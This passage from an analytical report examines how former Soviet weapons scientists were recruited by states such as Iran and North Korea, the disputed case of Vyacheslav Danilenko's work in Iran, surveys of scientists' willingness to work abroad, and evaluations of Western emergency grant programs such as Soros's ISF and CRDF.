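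The clearest example is Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg. The United States protested repeatedly that Iranian students were learning missile technology there, and in July 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service closed the students' program on national security grounds. The closure is strong evidence that the program existed and that Russia came to see it as a risk. It is unclear how much the students had learned or whether they later built missiles.

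Western critics accused Bauman Moscow State Technical University of providing similar training. When researchers from Parrish and Robinson's center spoke to its faculty in September 1999, they found a weak grasp of nonproliferation issues. The grant programs were poorly suited to this problem because they had not targeted technical universities, and a professor could work on a civilian project while still teaching missile design.

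### Why successful transfers are hard to see

In the table below, "strong" evidence is an official action or a participant's own account, "moderate" evidence comes from several people in a position to know, and "weak" evidence comes from secondhand sources or sources with a stake in the story.

| Case | Route | How outsiders learned of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miass engineers, 1992 | Group recruitment through a Russian agent | Police stopped them | Strong |
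| Makeyev engineers in North Korea, 1990s | Work abroad | Officials and a Russian designer talked | Moderate |
| Air-defense specialists in Iran, by 1998 | Employers sent staff on false papers | Russia's security service admitted it | Strong |
| Ukrainians at a North Korean launch, 1998 | Short visit | Chinese sources talked | Weak |
| Domaradskij, 1992 | Offer to the Chinese embassy | He wrote about it | Strong |
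| Biologists in Iran, 1990s | Work abroad | Colleagues told reporters | Moderate |
| Chemists in Syria, 1990s | Official joint center | Press reports | Weak |
| Iranian students in St. Petersburg, to 1998 | Teaching in Russia | Russia closed the program | Strong |

The cases show that recruitment happened and took several forms besides emigration. Tucker suspected other forms, such as selling weapons documents or "moonlighting by modem" for a foreign program, but had little direct evidence of them, and an expert who did either successfully would have left few traces.

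The recorded cases can't be used to estimate how often recruitment worked, because failed attempts are easier to find than successful ones. Suppose recruiters make 30 attempts and 10 succeed. If outsiders learn of half the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will know of 10 failures and 1 success. Recruitment will seem to work about 9 percent of the time, when the real figure is 33 percent. Surveys of scientists' willingness to go abroad avoid this bias, but they measure only intentions.

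The cases also can't show what would have happened without grants. The Miass attempt came before the ISTC opened. Most of the biologists whom Iran approached a few years later refused, but the center's grants may not explain why. In 1998 only 1,055 of its 17,800 grant recipients were former biological weapons specialists, so most of Biopreparat's scientists had no ISTC grant to lose. Tucker thought that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. Parrish and Robinson partly credited the programs for the lack of a large exodus, but ISTC officials conceded to them that this was difficult to prove.

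A successful recruitment could go undetected for a long time. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, worked in Iran for years before international inspectors learned of it.

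## Vyacheslav Danilenko and Iran's work with explosives

Danilenko worked for about 30 years at Chelyabinsk-70, the warhead institute that Baker visited in 1992, and later for about six years in Iran. What he did in Iran is disputed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programs, suspected that his knowledge helped Iran learn to set off a nuclear weapon, but he insists that he only taught people to make industrial diamonds.

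### From Chelyabinsk-70 to Tehran

Danilenko, born in 1934, joined the institute in the 1950s and worked in its gas dynamics group, which studied explosions and shock waves. Weapon designers need this research because an implosion weapon uses ordinary explosives to squeeze its nuclear core. In 1960 the head of the institute authorized a side project to see whether a shock wave could turn graphite into diamond. Danilenko and two colleagues were among those who succeeded in the early 1960s, according to Gorwitz's review of the scientific literature, *Vyacheslav Danilenko*. They produced nanodiamond, a powder of extremely small diamonds that manufacturers now add to polishes and lubricants. At first the institute recorded the results only in secret reports.

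Danilenko left in 1989 or 1991 and moved to Ukraine, where he went into the diamond business. In *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, David Albright, Brannan and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security write that he founded a nanodiamond company called ALIT in Kyiv. Albright, a former nuclear inspector, heads the institute, a Washington research group. But ALIT's director, Vladimir Padalko, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in an article translated by Worldcrunch, that Danilenko had worked in Padalko's company from 1992 to 1996. The journalist Gareth Porter writes that Danilenko also worked at a Ukrainian materials science institute and was involved with a second diamond company, Nanogroup.

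By the mid-1990s Danilenko was short of money. Albright and colleagues, who had seen internal IAEA documents, report that he contacted the Iranian embassy in mid-1995 and offered his expertise in nanodiamonds. Like Domaradskij, the biologist who wrote to the Chinese, he made the first approach himself. At the end of the year he heard from Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, who worked at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, and the two men signed a contract. According to Albright's institute, Shahmoradi also ran the Physics Research Center, the headquarters of Iran's secret nuclear work.

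Danilenko worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. He later told inspectors that he had given lectures and built a cylinder in which explosives could be set off. He said the cylinder was not meant for experiments on spherical systems, which are relevant to implosion weapons.

### How inspectors found him

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a large collection of documents from a member state about alleged Iranian weapons studies. By 2008 its inspectors were looking for a foreigner who might have helped with the explosives experiments. Digges (2008), summarizing a New York Times story for the environmental group Bellona, reported that the inspectors wanted information from a Russian scientist who they believed had advised Iran on his own rather than for the Russian government. Officials did not name him, but the description fits Danilenko.

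Two German publications profiled Danilenko in 2010, one using a pseudonym for him and the other only the initial of his surname. Investigators inspected ALIT's factory that December. Padalko said the IAEA and the US State Department had met with the company's scientists several times and were interested in Danilenko's work in Iran.

The IAEA (2011) made its suspicions public that November, still without naming him. It reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives and the equipment for monitoring the tests. A member state had told the agency that this expert spent much of his career on the same technology in his own country's nuclear weapons program. The agency had confirmed his years in Iran in three separate ways, including by asking him. Albright and the Washington Post had already identified him as Danilenko,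 about 15 years after he started work in Iran.

### Weapons expert or diamond maker

Albright's institute agreed with the IAEA and went further. Porter sided with Danilenko, as did Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who had led the IAEA's weapons inspections in Iraq. Kelley's objections were mostly about an explosives chamber that Danilenko had supposedly designed.

| Point in dispute | Weapons reading | Nanodiamond reading |
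|---|---|---|
| His career | Decades of explosives research for nuclear weapons | Decades of diamond research at an institute that also made weapons |
| Why Iran hired him | The head of the secret nuclear program wanted his weapons knowledge | A university scientist wanted help starting a diamond industry |
| What he did there | Helped Iran set off explosives precisely and measure the result | Lectured on making diamonds with explosives |
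| The chamber | Iran used his design for weapons experiments | It was useless for such experiments and may not have existed |

The IAEA suspected Danilenko of helping Iran with explosives, which he understood very well, and his denials mostly did not address this. He told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and was too much of a "computer dummy" to have modeled warheads. The agency had not called him a nuclear physicist, though Kommersant had reported that he helped with computer models. He also argued that Iran would never have let him leave so easily if he had known its secrets. He was more cautious with the IAEA, saying he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes.

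Albright called the innocent explanation "preposterous" and pointed out that Danilenko could get into serious trouble in Russia if he admitted to passing on weapons knowledge. That risk is a good reason not to give his denial much weight, but the denial isn't evidence of guilt, because an innocent man would have denied it too.

The evidence about Danilenko's career better supports the view that he worked on weapons. Porter, in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, claimed that he had worked only on nanodiamonds from the start, and that the member state had assumed otherwise because of where he worked. Porter relied on published papers and a history of diamond patents. But people at a secret weapons institute do not publish their weapons work, so we would expect a published record full of diamond research whether or not he also worked on weapons. Gorwitz, writing for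 Albright's institute, also found papers from 1987 and 1989 that were about explosives and measuring shock waves rather than making diamonds. Danilenko has described his diamond research in the early 1960s but not what else he did in the decades that followed.

Gorwitz is less convincing on how much Danilenko personally contributed to weapons. Much of Gorwitz's case is that Danilenko's group did weapons research and that he must have known about it. Gorwitz also concedes that open sources do not show how much Danilenko shared with the Iranians.

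Who employed Danilenko matters more. Porter maintained that Shahmoradi took over the Physics Research Center only later, and that Sharif University was a natural place to hire a diamond specialist because it was a leader in the field. His evidence for the university's standing was a nanotechnology institute it founded in 2005, ten years after the contract, so it cannot explain why anyone there wanted Danilenko. If Albright's institute is right about Shahmoradi's position, the diamond story is harder to believe. Iran told the IAEA that the Physics Research Center's job was to prepare for nuclear attacks and advise the defense ministry.

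The most specific technical evidence concerns an explosives test that Iran reportedly carried out in 2003. Albright and colleagues write that the IAEA saw a "remarkable similarity" between a measuring technique in the account of this test and one in a paper Danilenko had co-written. The paper was more than a decade old by then, and Danilenko had left Iran before the test. A direct transfer seems more likely than Iranian researchers finding the paper in a library, because they had been in contact with him for six years and, according to Albright, Shahmoradi had bought equipment for him to use. The larger uncertainty is whether the test happened, since the account of it came from a member state that Porter believed was Israel.

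Albright's institute studied scientists who had helped secret nuclear programs and found that all of them had first offered some harmless service as a cover. Its argument from this finding deserves less weight than it may seem to, because the finding does not show how many scientists who offer harmless services also help such programs, and presumably most do not.

The evidence suggests that Danilenko's knowledge probably helped Iran's explosives work, but it is much less clear whether he intended it to. Arab News, citing the Washington Post, reported that he told inspectors he had thought he was only assisting civilian engineering projects. He may have believed that, or he may have preferred not to ask.

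### The chamber at Parchin

The IAEA also reported in 2011 that, according to member states, Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests in 2000 at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The agency found satellite images consistent with this claim and used one of Danilenko's publications to confirm some of the chamber's features. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 but had not gone to the building said to house the chamber.

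Kelley argued in *The Parchin Puzzle* that the story made no sense. Weapons programs usually do such tests outdoors, and a country that wants to hide them can use a tunnel, as Pakistan did. A chamber would collect uranium traces in one building, where inspectors could easily find them, and this building stood beside a busy road. Kelley also thought the dates were impossible. Danilenko had written that he was designing a diamond chamber between 1990 and 2000, which left no time to build and install such a huge vessel in 2000.

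*The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Kelley was a fellow, raised similar doubts. It noted that the only public evidence for the chamber was a simple drawing that was reportedly based on an eyewitness's description and resembled one in Danilenko's book. The chamber also seemed too large for some weapons experiments and too small for others.

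These are good reasons for Iran not to have built the chamber, but governments sometimes build things that their critics consider unwise. The argument about dates also holds only if construction could not have started before Danilenko finished the design.

In Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim*, Porter pointed out that Danilenko's last patented diamond chamber could hold a much smaller explosion than the one alleged at Parchin. Unnamed diplomats had said that the Parchin chamber was far too big for making diamonds, and that Padalko had told inspectors Danilenko helped build it. Porter suspected the diplomats of confusing the chamber with Danilenko's diamond work. The SIPRI essay weakens both arguments about size, because it describes the alleged chamber as the next step in Danilenko's plans for diamond production. Danilenko could therefore have conceived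 a bigger chamber for making diamonds, while Iran wanted it for another purpose.

Even Albright conceded that the IAEA had not established what part, if any, Danilenko played in the chamber. Jeffrey Lewis took a middle position in Arms Control Wonk's *Detonation Chamber at Parchin* (2012). He made fun of the drawing, whose door looked too small for an adult, but thought there was "pretty decent evidence" of some kind of chamber. Most of that evidence was Danilenko's presence in Iran, so it is circular to use the chamber as evidence of what he was doing there.

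The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) provided some better evidence. The agency's director general had visited the building that September and found no chamber, only signs of recent renovation. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but samples showed no trace of them. New satellite images supported earlier indications that a large cylinder had been at the site in the summer of 2000. The agency could not tell what the cylinder had been for, and said that Iran's construction work there since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to check.

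The agency had become more cautious about Danilenko, writing that Iran "could have benefitted" from the foreign expert. Iran confirmed that he had been in the country from 1996 to 2001 and repeated that he was there for nanodiamonds. But Iran also said it had needed a related explosives technology for conventional weapons since the mid-1990s. By Iran's own account, its military was interested in this area of explosives research at about the time Danilenko arrived. That makes a purely civilian use of his knowledge less likely, even if Iran had no nuclear purpose.

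The assessment satisfied few people. Iran Watch complained in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that the agency had mostly repeated its 2011 evidence. Truthout, in *IAEA’s Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims*, accused the agency of defending an account that had already been discredited.

Israel later seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. Using its papers and photographs, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2018), in *New Information about the Parchin Site*, concluded that the site had been involved in explosives tests related to nuclear weapons before 2004. This strengthens the case that Iran did weapons work at Parchin and weakens Kelley's argument that the site was implausible. It does not settle Danilenko's role, since Iran could have run such tests without his help. Readers who share Porter's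 suspicion that Israel supplied the earlier evidence may also doubt the archive, because it came through Israel.

### A specialist outside the grant system

It is unclear whether Danilenko or ALIT ever received money from the ISTC, the STCU or a similar program. The IAEA, Porter and Kommersant mention no such funding, but they were not writing about grants, so this is only weak evidence that there was none. The programs' project records would be a better source.

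The timing suggests that a grant would have had to come quickly. When Danilenko contacted the embassy in mid-1995, the Moscow center had been making grants for little more than a year and the Kyiv center was just starting. He had left the weapons complex at least four years earlier.

Danilenko was also an awkward case for a system that relied on institutes to apply and on governments to vouch for their own experts. He had learned his trade in Russia, lived in Ukraine and worked for a private company. Russia had little reason to put forward someone who had left, and Ukraine may not have known exactly what he had done at Chelyabinsk-70. The system was likely to miss people who had quit early, who may have been the most used to looking for customers.

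In one sense Danilenko had already redirected himself, by using a skill from a weapons institute to make a civilian product in a private company. This was roughly what IPP projects were meant to achieve. But his skill was "dual-use", with both civilian and military applications, and the diamond business gave him a respectable reason to call an Iranian embassy and Iran a respectable reason to hire him. Moving a weapons expert into commerce can reduce the need for money while making it easier to meet buyers, and the programs had little influence over someone who no longer depended on a grant.

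Danilenko's money trouble fits the theory that hardship leads scientists to sell their expertise, although he seems to have been a struggling businessman rather than a state scientist waiting for wages. A research grant might have kept him in Ukraine, but he might also have accepted both the grant and the work in Iran, since most grants were part-time.

Padalko knew that Danilenko was in Iran, what he was supposed to be working on and that he was giving lectures. A sponsor who kept in touch with ALIT might have heard this in the late 1990s, long before inspectors went looking for Danilenko. Finding out what was in the lectures would have been much harder. The IAEA questioned Danilenko, visited his old company and inspected the building at Parchin, and still could not establish how much he had told the Iranians.

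## Surveys of scientists' willingness to work abroad

Recorded cases include only scientists who were caught or who later talked. Two surveys, published in 2001 and 2005, instead asked Russian scientists whether they would work abroad. For the first, the sociologist Valentin Tikhonov questioned staff in eight nuclear and missile cities. He reached people inside the nuclear weapons complex but did not test whether Western grants made a difference. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, ran the second. They compared scientists who had received Western grants with scientists who had not, but Minatom did not let Ball and Gerber into its institutes.

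### Tikhonov's survey of nuclear and missile cities

Tikhonov specialized in migration and had studied the closed cities several times in the 1990s, once for RAND. The Carnegie Endowment commissioned the new survey, and the John Merck Fund, a private foundation, paid for it. Tikhonov covered five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. Warhead designers worked in Sarov and Snezhinsk, while Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny were production centers. The missile enterprises were in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev. The engineers whom police had stopped at the Moscow airport in 1992 were from Miass.

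| Tikhonov's findings | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Said conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Interested in leaving | 14% would like to work outside Russia | 25% would like to emigrate |
| Least selective answer | 6% would move "any place at all" | 21% would work in another country's military complex |

In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month, well below the average Russian wage, though in early 1992 their pay had been above average. At the ISTC's top rate, a senior scientist could earn more in three days than most of these employees earned in a month. RFE/RL (2001) applied the $50 figure to all eight cities, but it applies only to the nuclear ones. In the missile enterprises, 40 to 55 percent of staff thought they were paid a third to a half of what they should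 have been.

Pay had been even worse a few years earlier. Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, reports that pay at Snezhinsk averaged about $30 a month in 1996 and did not always arrive. That October the institute's director, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself, partly out of shame that his staff had gone unpaid for five months.

People were probably less poor than their official wages suggested, though. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), which draws on a study of three nuclear cities including Snezhinsk, asks how scientists with incomes under $100 a month could afford cars. Second jobs are an obvious part of the answer. They also worried Jon Wolfsthal of Carnegie, who said at the survey's launch that top experts were already looking for work outside their "official responsibilities". But a second job could just as easily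 be repairing televisions as advising a foreign laboratory, so the 58 percent figure is better evidence of hardship than of proliferation.

In Tikhonov's figures, people in the nuclear cities reported more hardship than the other group on both measures in the table, yet a smaller share of them wanted to work abroad. This runs against the income argument for grants, which implies that the poorest experts should be the most willing to leave. Carnegie's summary gives no sample sizes, but with about 100 respondents in each group, a gap of 11 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

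The comparison does not show that money was unimportant, because the two groups differed in other ways. Nuclear experts lived under tighter restrictions than missile specialists and may have been more guarded with interviewers. The questions also differed, and someone who wants to work abroad for a few years may not want to emigrate. Still, it fits the view of Parachini and colleagues that barriers other than money held many experts back.

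Most of Tikhonov's figures also don't specify a destination, so a physicist who hoped for a job in California would count toward the 14 percent. Alexander Pikayev, who co-wrote the introduction to Tikhonov's study, said in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001) that many scientists had left the closed cities, but had gone to the West. The 6 percent who would go anywhere are closer to the group that Western governments feared. One respondent said the destination did not matter as long as the job paid, because "I will be working, not robbing or killing".

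The 21 percent of missile staff who said they would join another country's military complex are more worrying, because they were willing to do weapons work. But that could have meant working on a French or Chinese missile program as well as an Iranian one.

Representative Ellen Tauscher read the results less cautiously. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Congresswoman Tauscher Discusses* (2001), she used the launch to attack President George W. Bush's proposed cuts to the programs and said that the country Russian scientists chose depended on "who is the highest bidder". If that were generally true, far more than 14 percent of nuclear experts should have wanted to work abroad, because almost any foreign employer could have paid more than $50 a month.

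### Ball and Gerber's comparison of grant holders with other scientists

Conditions had begun to improve by October 2001, when Ball and Gerber held focus groups with Russian nuclear physicists. Their summary, *From Crisis to Transition*, calls the usual picture of a science in crisis "one-sided and misleading". The physicists still complained about low pay and lack of respect. But state funding had stabilized, and foreign and Russian grants had made it possible to earn a decent living as a scientist.

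This raised the question of whether the grants also made scientists less likely to help a hostile state. After the ISTC had been making grants for about ten years, Ball and Gerber wrote in a policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbors, that they had "seen no evidence that these programs are effective".

Their survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes across Russia. Ball described it in a December 2004 lecture, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied. As far as Ball knew, it was the first systematic comparison of participants in the American programs with nonparticipants.

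Ball reported that 21 percent of the scientists would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria to work in their field. The figure was 12 percent among those with a Western grant and 25 percent among those without one. Western grant holders were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants. Women, older scientists and people living in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

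Ball concluded that "the programs work". Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, also judged the programs a success overall, but warned that policymakers had to deal with the one-fifth of respondents who would still consider working in a rogue state.

The percentages from the lecture do not quite fit together. If half the sample had a Western grant, rates of 12 percent for grant holders and 25 percent for everyone else would average 18.5 percent, or at most about 19 with rounding, which is below the overall figure of 21 percent. The overall figure may have been weighted to represent a population with fewer grant holders. The three rates would agree if about 31 percent of scientists had Western grants. If there was no weighting, one of the rates must be wrong. If the 25 percent figure is wrong, the rate for scientists without grants would be 30 percent. If the 12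 percent figure is wrong, the rate for grant holders would be 17 percent. The gap between the groups could then be anywhere from 8 to 18 points, but grant holders would be less willing to go in every case.

The reported gap of 13 points very probably reflects a real difference between grant holders and other scientists, though it is harder to say why they differed. With about 300 people in each group, the usual 95 percent margin of error would put the true gap between roughly 7 and 19 points. The real margin is probably wider, because the scientists came from only twenty institutes and colleagues often share circumstances and opinions. If this made the sample only 40 percent as informative as its size suggests, the range would be about 3 to 23 points.

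### Whether the grants caused the difference

Scientists chose whether to apply for Western grants, and reviewers then chose among the applicants. Both choices could favor people who were already unlikely to go to Iran, such as a physicist with good English and friends at a German university. This selection bias could produce a gap between grant recipients and other scientists even if the grants had no effect.

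A hypothetical example shows how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose 8 percent of scientists with good Western contacts would consider working in one of the four countries, compared with 29 percent of those without, and that grants change nobody's mind. If 80 percent of grant holders but only 20 percent of other scientists have good contacts, the survey rates would be about 12 percent for grant holders and 25 percent for the others, matching what Ball and Gerber found. If those shares are 60 and 40 percent instead, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Selection could easily account for some of the difference, but it would have to be very strong to account for all of it.

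In awarding grants, American reviewers sometimes favored institutes that worried them. If people at those institutes were more tempted to leave, the survey would understate what the grants achieved.

Statistical controls can correct for differences that a questionnaire records, such as age, sex and location, but they correct much less for unrecorded ones, such as ambition, loyalty or a friendship with a foreign colleague.

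The comparison with Russian grants is the survey's best evidence that selection does not fully explain the results. Scientists with Russian grants had also won research funding, so they were probably more like the Western grant holders in talent and energy than the rest of the sample was. Yet they were more willing than the Western grant holders to consider the four countries. This suggests that Western grants had an effect that Russian ones did not, perhaps because they paid more or gave scientists foreign colleagues whose respect they wanted to keep. However, scientists needed foreign contacts to win many Western grants, so the comparison reduces selection bias but does not eliminate it.

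Refused applicants are another useful comparison group, because they had also wanted Western money and been willing to deal with Western sponsors. Ball's figure of 25 percent combines them with people who had never applied. A separate rate would have been imprecise anyway, because there were only about 70 refused applicants. If their rate had also been 25 percent, the margin of error would have put the gap with grant holders anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. Refusal could also have made some of them bitter and more open to other offers. A later study of George Soros's emergency grants was better able to avoid selection bias, because a simple eligibility rule determined who got the money.

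The survey's funding is another reason for caution. The State Department's ISTC program paid for it to evaluate its own work, and Ball's employer, Lawrence Livermore, took part in ISTC projects. The two main findings, that the threat continued and that the program reduced it, were both arguments for a bigger budget. Ball ended her lecture by calling for adequate funding. None of this shows that she and Gerber slanted their results, and their memo suggests that they did not assume the programs were successful.

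A greater danger is that respondents were not fully candid. If they knew or guessed that an American agency was behind the questions, those who depended on American grants had a reason to say they would never work in Iran. Scientists without grants had less to lose by being frank. The two groups could therefore have answered differently even if they were equally likely to go.

### Who was missing from the survey

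Minatom's refusal excluded the warhead designers at Sarov and Snezhinsk, although nuclear weapons experts had been the largest group on early ISTC projects. Ball said that she and Gerber had instead looked for scientists in fields that could relate to weapons research outside Minatom's programs. The abstract of their article refers to "Russian WMD scientists", which is too broad a label because only some of the sample had weapons experience.

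Weapons scientists at the twenty institutes answered much like their civilian colleagues, but this is only weak evidence that Minatom's scientists would have done so too, because they had different secrets, restrictions and wages. Tikhonov's results suggest that such differences can matter, since his nuclear and missile experts gave quite different answers. The two surveys' figures are also not directly comparable. Tikhonov's 14 percent is for work anywhere outside Russia, while Ball and Gerber's 21 percent is for four specific countries, so the higher figure does not mean that scientists outside Minatom were the greater risk.

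Ball and Gerber found no sign, among the people they questioned, that years of secrecy rules and security checks had made weapons scientists more reluctant to work for a hostile state. This can also be read as bad news, since those years might have been expected to have that effect.

Both surveys also concentrated on people who still worked in the weapons complex or in scientific institutes, so they would have missed Danilenko. They would also have missed scientists who had already emigrated, whether to Iran or to the United States.

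### Considering a job and taking one

It is easier to say yes to a hypothetical job than to take a real one, which requires finding an employer and moving a family. Scientists who would consider a job in one of the four countries were also not necessarily willing to build weapons there. Ball's summary says only that work in the scientists' fields "could involve" weapons projects. A biologist who said yes could have been thinking of a teaching post in Damascus.

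Weiner later wrote that polls showed many Russian weapons experts were willing to work on military programs for countries including North Korea, Syria, Iran and Iraq. This appears to combine findings from the two surveys. The missile staff Tikhonov surveyed said they would do military work but did not name those countries. The scientists Ball and Gerber surveyed would consider working in those countries, but did not necessarily have military work in mind.

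According to the Wilson Center summary, most of Ball and Gerber's respondents felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research and put Russia's interests above their own. A majority also approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. These attitudes may help explain why so few people acted, since they could have restrained some of those who said they would consider going.

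Very few of the experts willing to work abroad seem to have left. If 21 percent of 10,000 key experts would consider a job in one of the four countries, that is 2,100 people. At most a few dozen former Soviet experts are known to have worked for such states. Many cases surely went unrecorded, but the total would approach 2,100 only if there were dozens of unrecorded cases for every known one.

It is difficult to estimate from the survey results how much proliferation the grants prevented. Taken at face value, a fall from 25 to 12 percent means that grants roughly halved the number of scientists who might leave. If grants worked equally well on everyone who was tempted, actual departures would also halve. If they worked mainly on people who were only mildly curious and would never have gone, departures would hardly change. If they worked best on desperate people who were close to accepting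 an offer, the benefit would be larger than the survey suggests.

In other respects the surveys probably understated the danger. Some people who would go to North Korea would not admit it to a stranger, especially in a closed city. Questions about moving also miss scientists who would sell their knowledge without emigrating. In The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), Weiner said the American programs neglected this risk too, by paying too little attention to the internet and to what scientists presented at conferences in places like Iran.

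The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Expertise Being Sold for “Peanuts”* summarizes a Russian press report of one such arrangement. A scientist at Dubna, a nuclear research center north of Moscow, was reportedly solving problems by e-mail for the Iranian Academy of Sciences at $300 to $500 each. This is a single secondhand account, and it does not show that the problems were related to weapons. But even $300 was at least six months' pay for most employees in the nuclear cities Tikhonov studied, and a scientist working this way could honestly have told an interviewer that he had no plans to leave Russia.

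## Emergency grants from the Soros foundation and CRDF, and their measured effects

Ball and Gerber could not be sure that Western grants had changed anyone's mind, because of selection bias. In an earlier program, George Soros's International Science Foundation (ISF) gave $500 each in 1993 to scientists in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers since 1988. The economist Ina Ganguli later used that rule to estimate the grants' effects, which largely avoided selection bias, though the program wasn't designed for this. Most recipients were basic researchers, not weapons experts, so her study bears only indirectly on proliferation.

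### How the Soros grants reached scientists in four months

Two physicists, Lev Okun and Mikhail Voloshin, proposed an international fund for Soviet science around the time of the August 1991 coup. Physics Today reported their estimate that between 2,000 and 7,000 senior people worked in basic research, and that giving each $20,000 to $25,000 would cost about $100 million a year. French President François Mitterrand took up the idea, but the European association that grew out of it had not yet funded anything when Soros announced his own fund on December 9, 1992. He pledged $100 million over two years, which he said was 20 percent of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rate at the time, according to Physics Today's *Soros Fund Launches 'Noah's Ark' with $100 Million for Science in FSU* (1993).

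Soros was spending his own money, so he did not need a treaty or a parliament's approval. He chose to pay scientists directly instead of through their institutes, and first planned to give about $6 million in stipends to 6,000 to 7,000 people. The American Physical Society was already running a similar program with expert reviewers, and it gave $1.27 million to 2,561 scientists between June 1992 and June 1993. Physics Today (1993) reports that the reviewers soon had so many proposals that the society asked them to approve or reject each one instead of grading it.

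The ISF used no reviewers for its emergency grants. According to a draft of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), applicants had to list three articles published since 1988, either in international journals or in one of about 100 leading Soviet ones. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on research, had worked abroad for no more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Everyone who met these conditions received $500. The first payments went out about four months after the announcement, roughly a year before the ISTC opened.

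Ganguli estimates that the $500 grant equaled about a year's salary, which may be too low. In December 1992 a senior physicist earned up to $12 a month, less than a bus driver, and would have needed more than three years to earn $500. More than 28,000 scientists eventually received the grant. The grants cost about $14 million in total, enough to fund about 44 ISTC projects of average size. The ISF did not check how recipients spent the money, and many later remembered living on it.

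About 2,000 of the recipients also won a $1,000 team grant. The ISF scored applicants by how often the journals they had published in were cited, and chose the top scorers in each field. The winners had to divide the money among their research teams and could not include their bosses or close relatives.

The ISF's larger research grants did go through expert review. Webb's *Societies Aid In Large-Scale Effort To Support Russian Science* reports that more than 200 American and European scientists helped select about 900 proposals. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Will Not Fund Soros Project* puts the budget for long-term grants of $10,000 to $100,000 each at about $46 million.

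Soros meant this support as a stopgap and offered to match government contributions. But Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that other donors did not follow with more permanent support, and that Soros cut the foundation back after about three years. By then Russian counterintelligence had accused his organizations of gathering intelligence. *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts his total spending at more than $130 million from 1993 to 1996, while Ganguli's draft cites a reported figure of over $250 million.

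### CRDF and its joint research grants

The Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF) took much longer to start. Representative George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, proposed it in 1992, and Congress authorized it that October. The law, codified as *Research and Development Foundation*, directed the new body to offer scientists "alternatives to emigration", support the conversion of defense research to civilian work and help build a market economy. A parallel provision added the aim of preventing weapons proliferation.

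Congress had authorized CRDF but had not secured enough money to open it. In 1995, Soros gave $5 million and the Defense Department matched it from Nunn-Lugar funds, according to the National Science Foundation's *New Foundation to Support Research Collaborations* (1995). CRDF was legally independent of the government and could accept private and foreign donations. Its board first met in September 1995 and invited proposals in November. APS News' *CRDF Announces Cooperative Grants Program* gives July 1996 as the date for the first awards, nearly four years after Congress passed the law.

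CRDF's main program paid for joint projects by American and former Soviet scientists, who had to apply together. Most of the money went to the former Soviet side for pay, equipment and travel, while the Americans could usually charge only travel, supplies and stipends for graduate students. Grants averaged about $60,000 over two years, less than a fifth of the funding for an average ISTC project. CRDF's *2001 Program Report* (2001) records more than 1,600 proposals that year and 144 awards, a success rate of 9 percent.

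Forty-three percent of the winning teams included at least one scientist with experience of defense research, so the figure does not give the share of weapons experts among all participants. The ISTC's American reviewers wanted weapons experts to make up at least half of a project's staff, whereas CRDF chose projects on scientific merit and tried to attract applications from weapons scientists. CRDF hoped that working with Americans for several years would commit them to the norms of open science.

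From 1998, CRDF also offered government agencies, companies and universities its system for transferring funds and equipment to former Soviet institutes. Agencies used the system to help move weapons scientists into civilian research. CRDF staff also reviewed and managed projects for the State and Defense departments.

Wulf (2008), a member of CRDF's board, told Congress in *Testimony Before the House Science Subcommittee on Research and Science Education* that by 2008 CRDF's own research grants had supported about 8,000 scientists at a cost of $78 million. One example was Verta, an institute in St. Petersburg where two dozen former biological weapons scientists worked with a small California company on an oral tuberculosis drug, with CRDF's help. This is a good example of redirection, but CRDF had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the example or the totals what these scientists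 would have done without a grant.

### Comparing scientists on either side of a cutoff

The ISF's publication rule let Ganguli estimate the effect of the money using regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Comparing everyone who got $500 with everyone who did not would have exaggerated the effect, because productive scientists were more likely to qualify.

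Her draft gives the example of two Moscow physicists of about the same age with similar specialties. Both published two papers in 1992. One had published another paper in 1988 and the other in 1987. Only the physicist with the 1988 paper was eligible for the grant. If scientists who narrowly qualified did much better after 1993 than those who narrowly missed, the grant is the likely reason.

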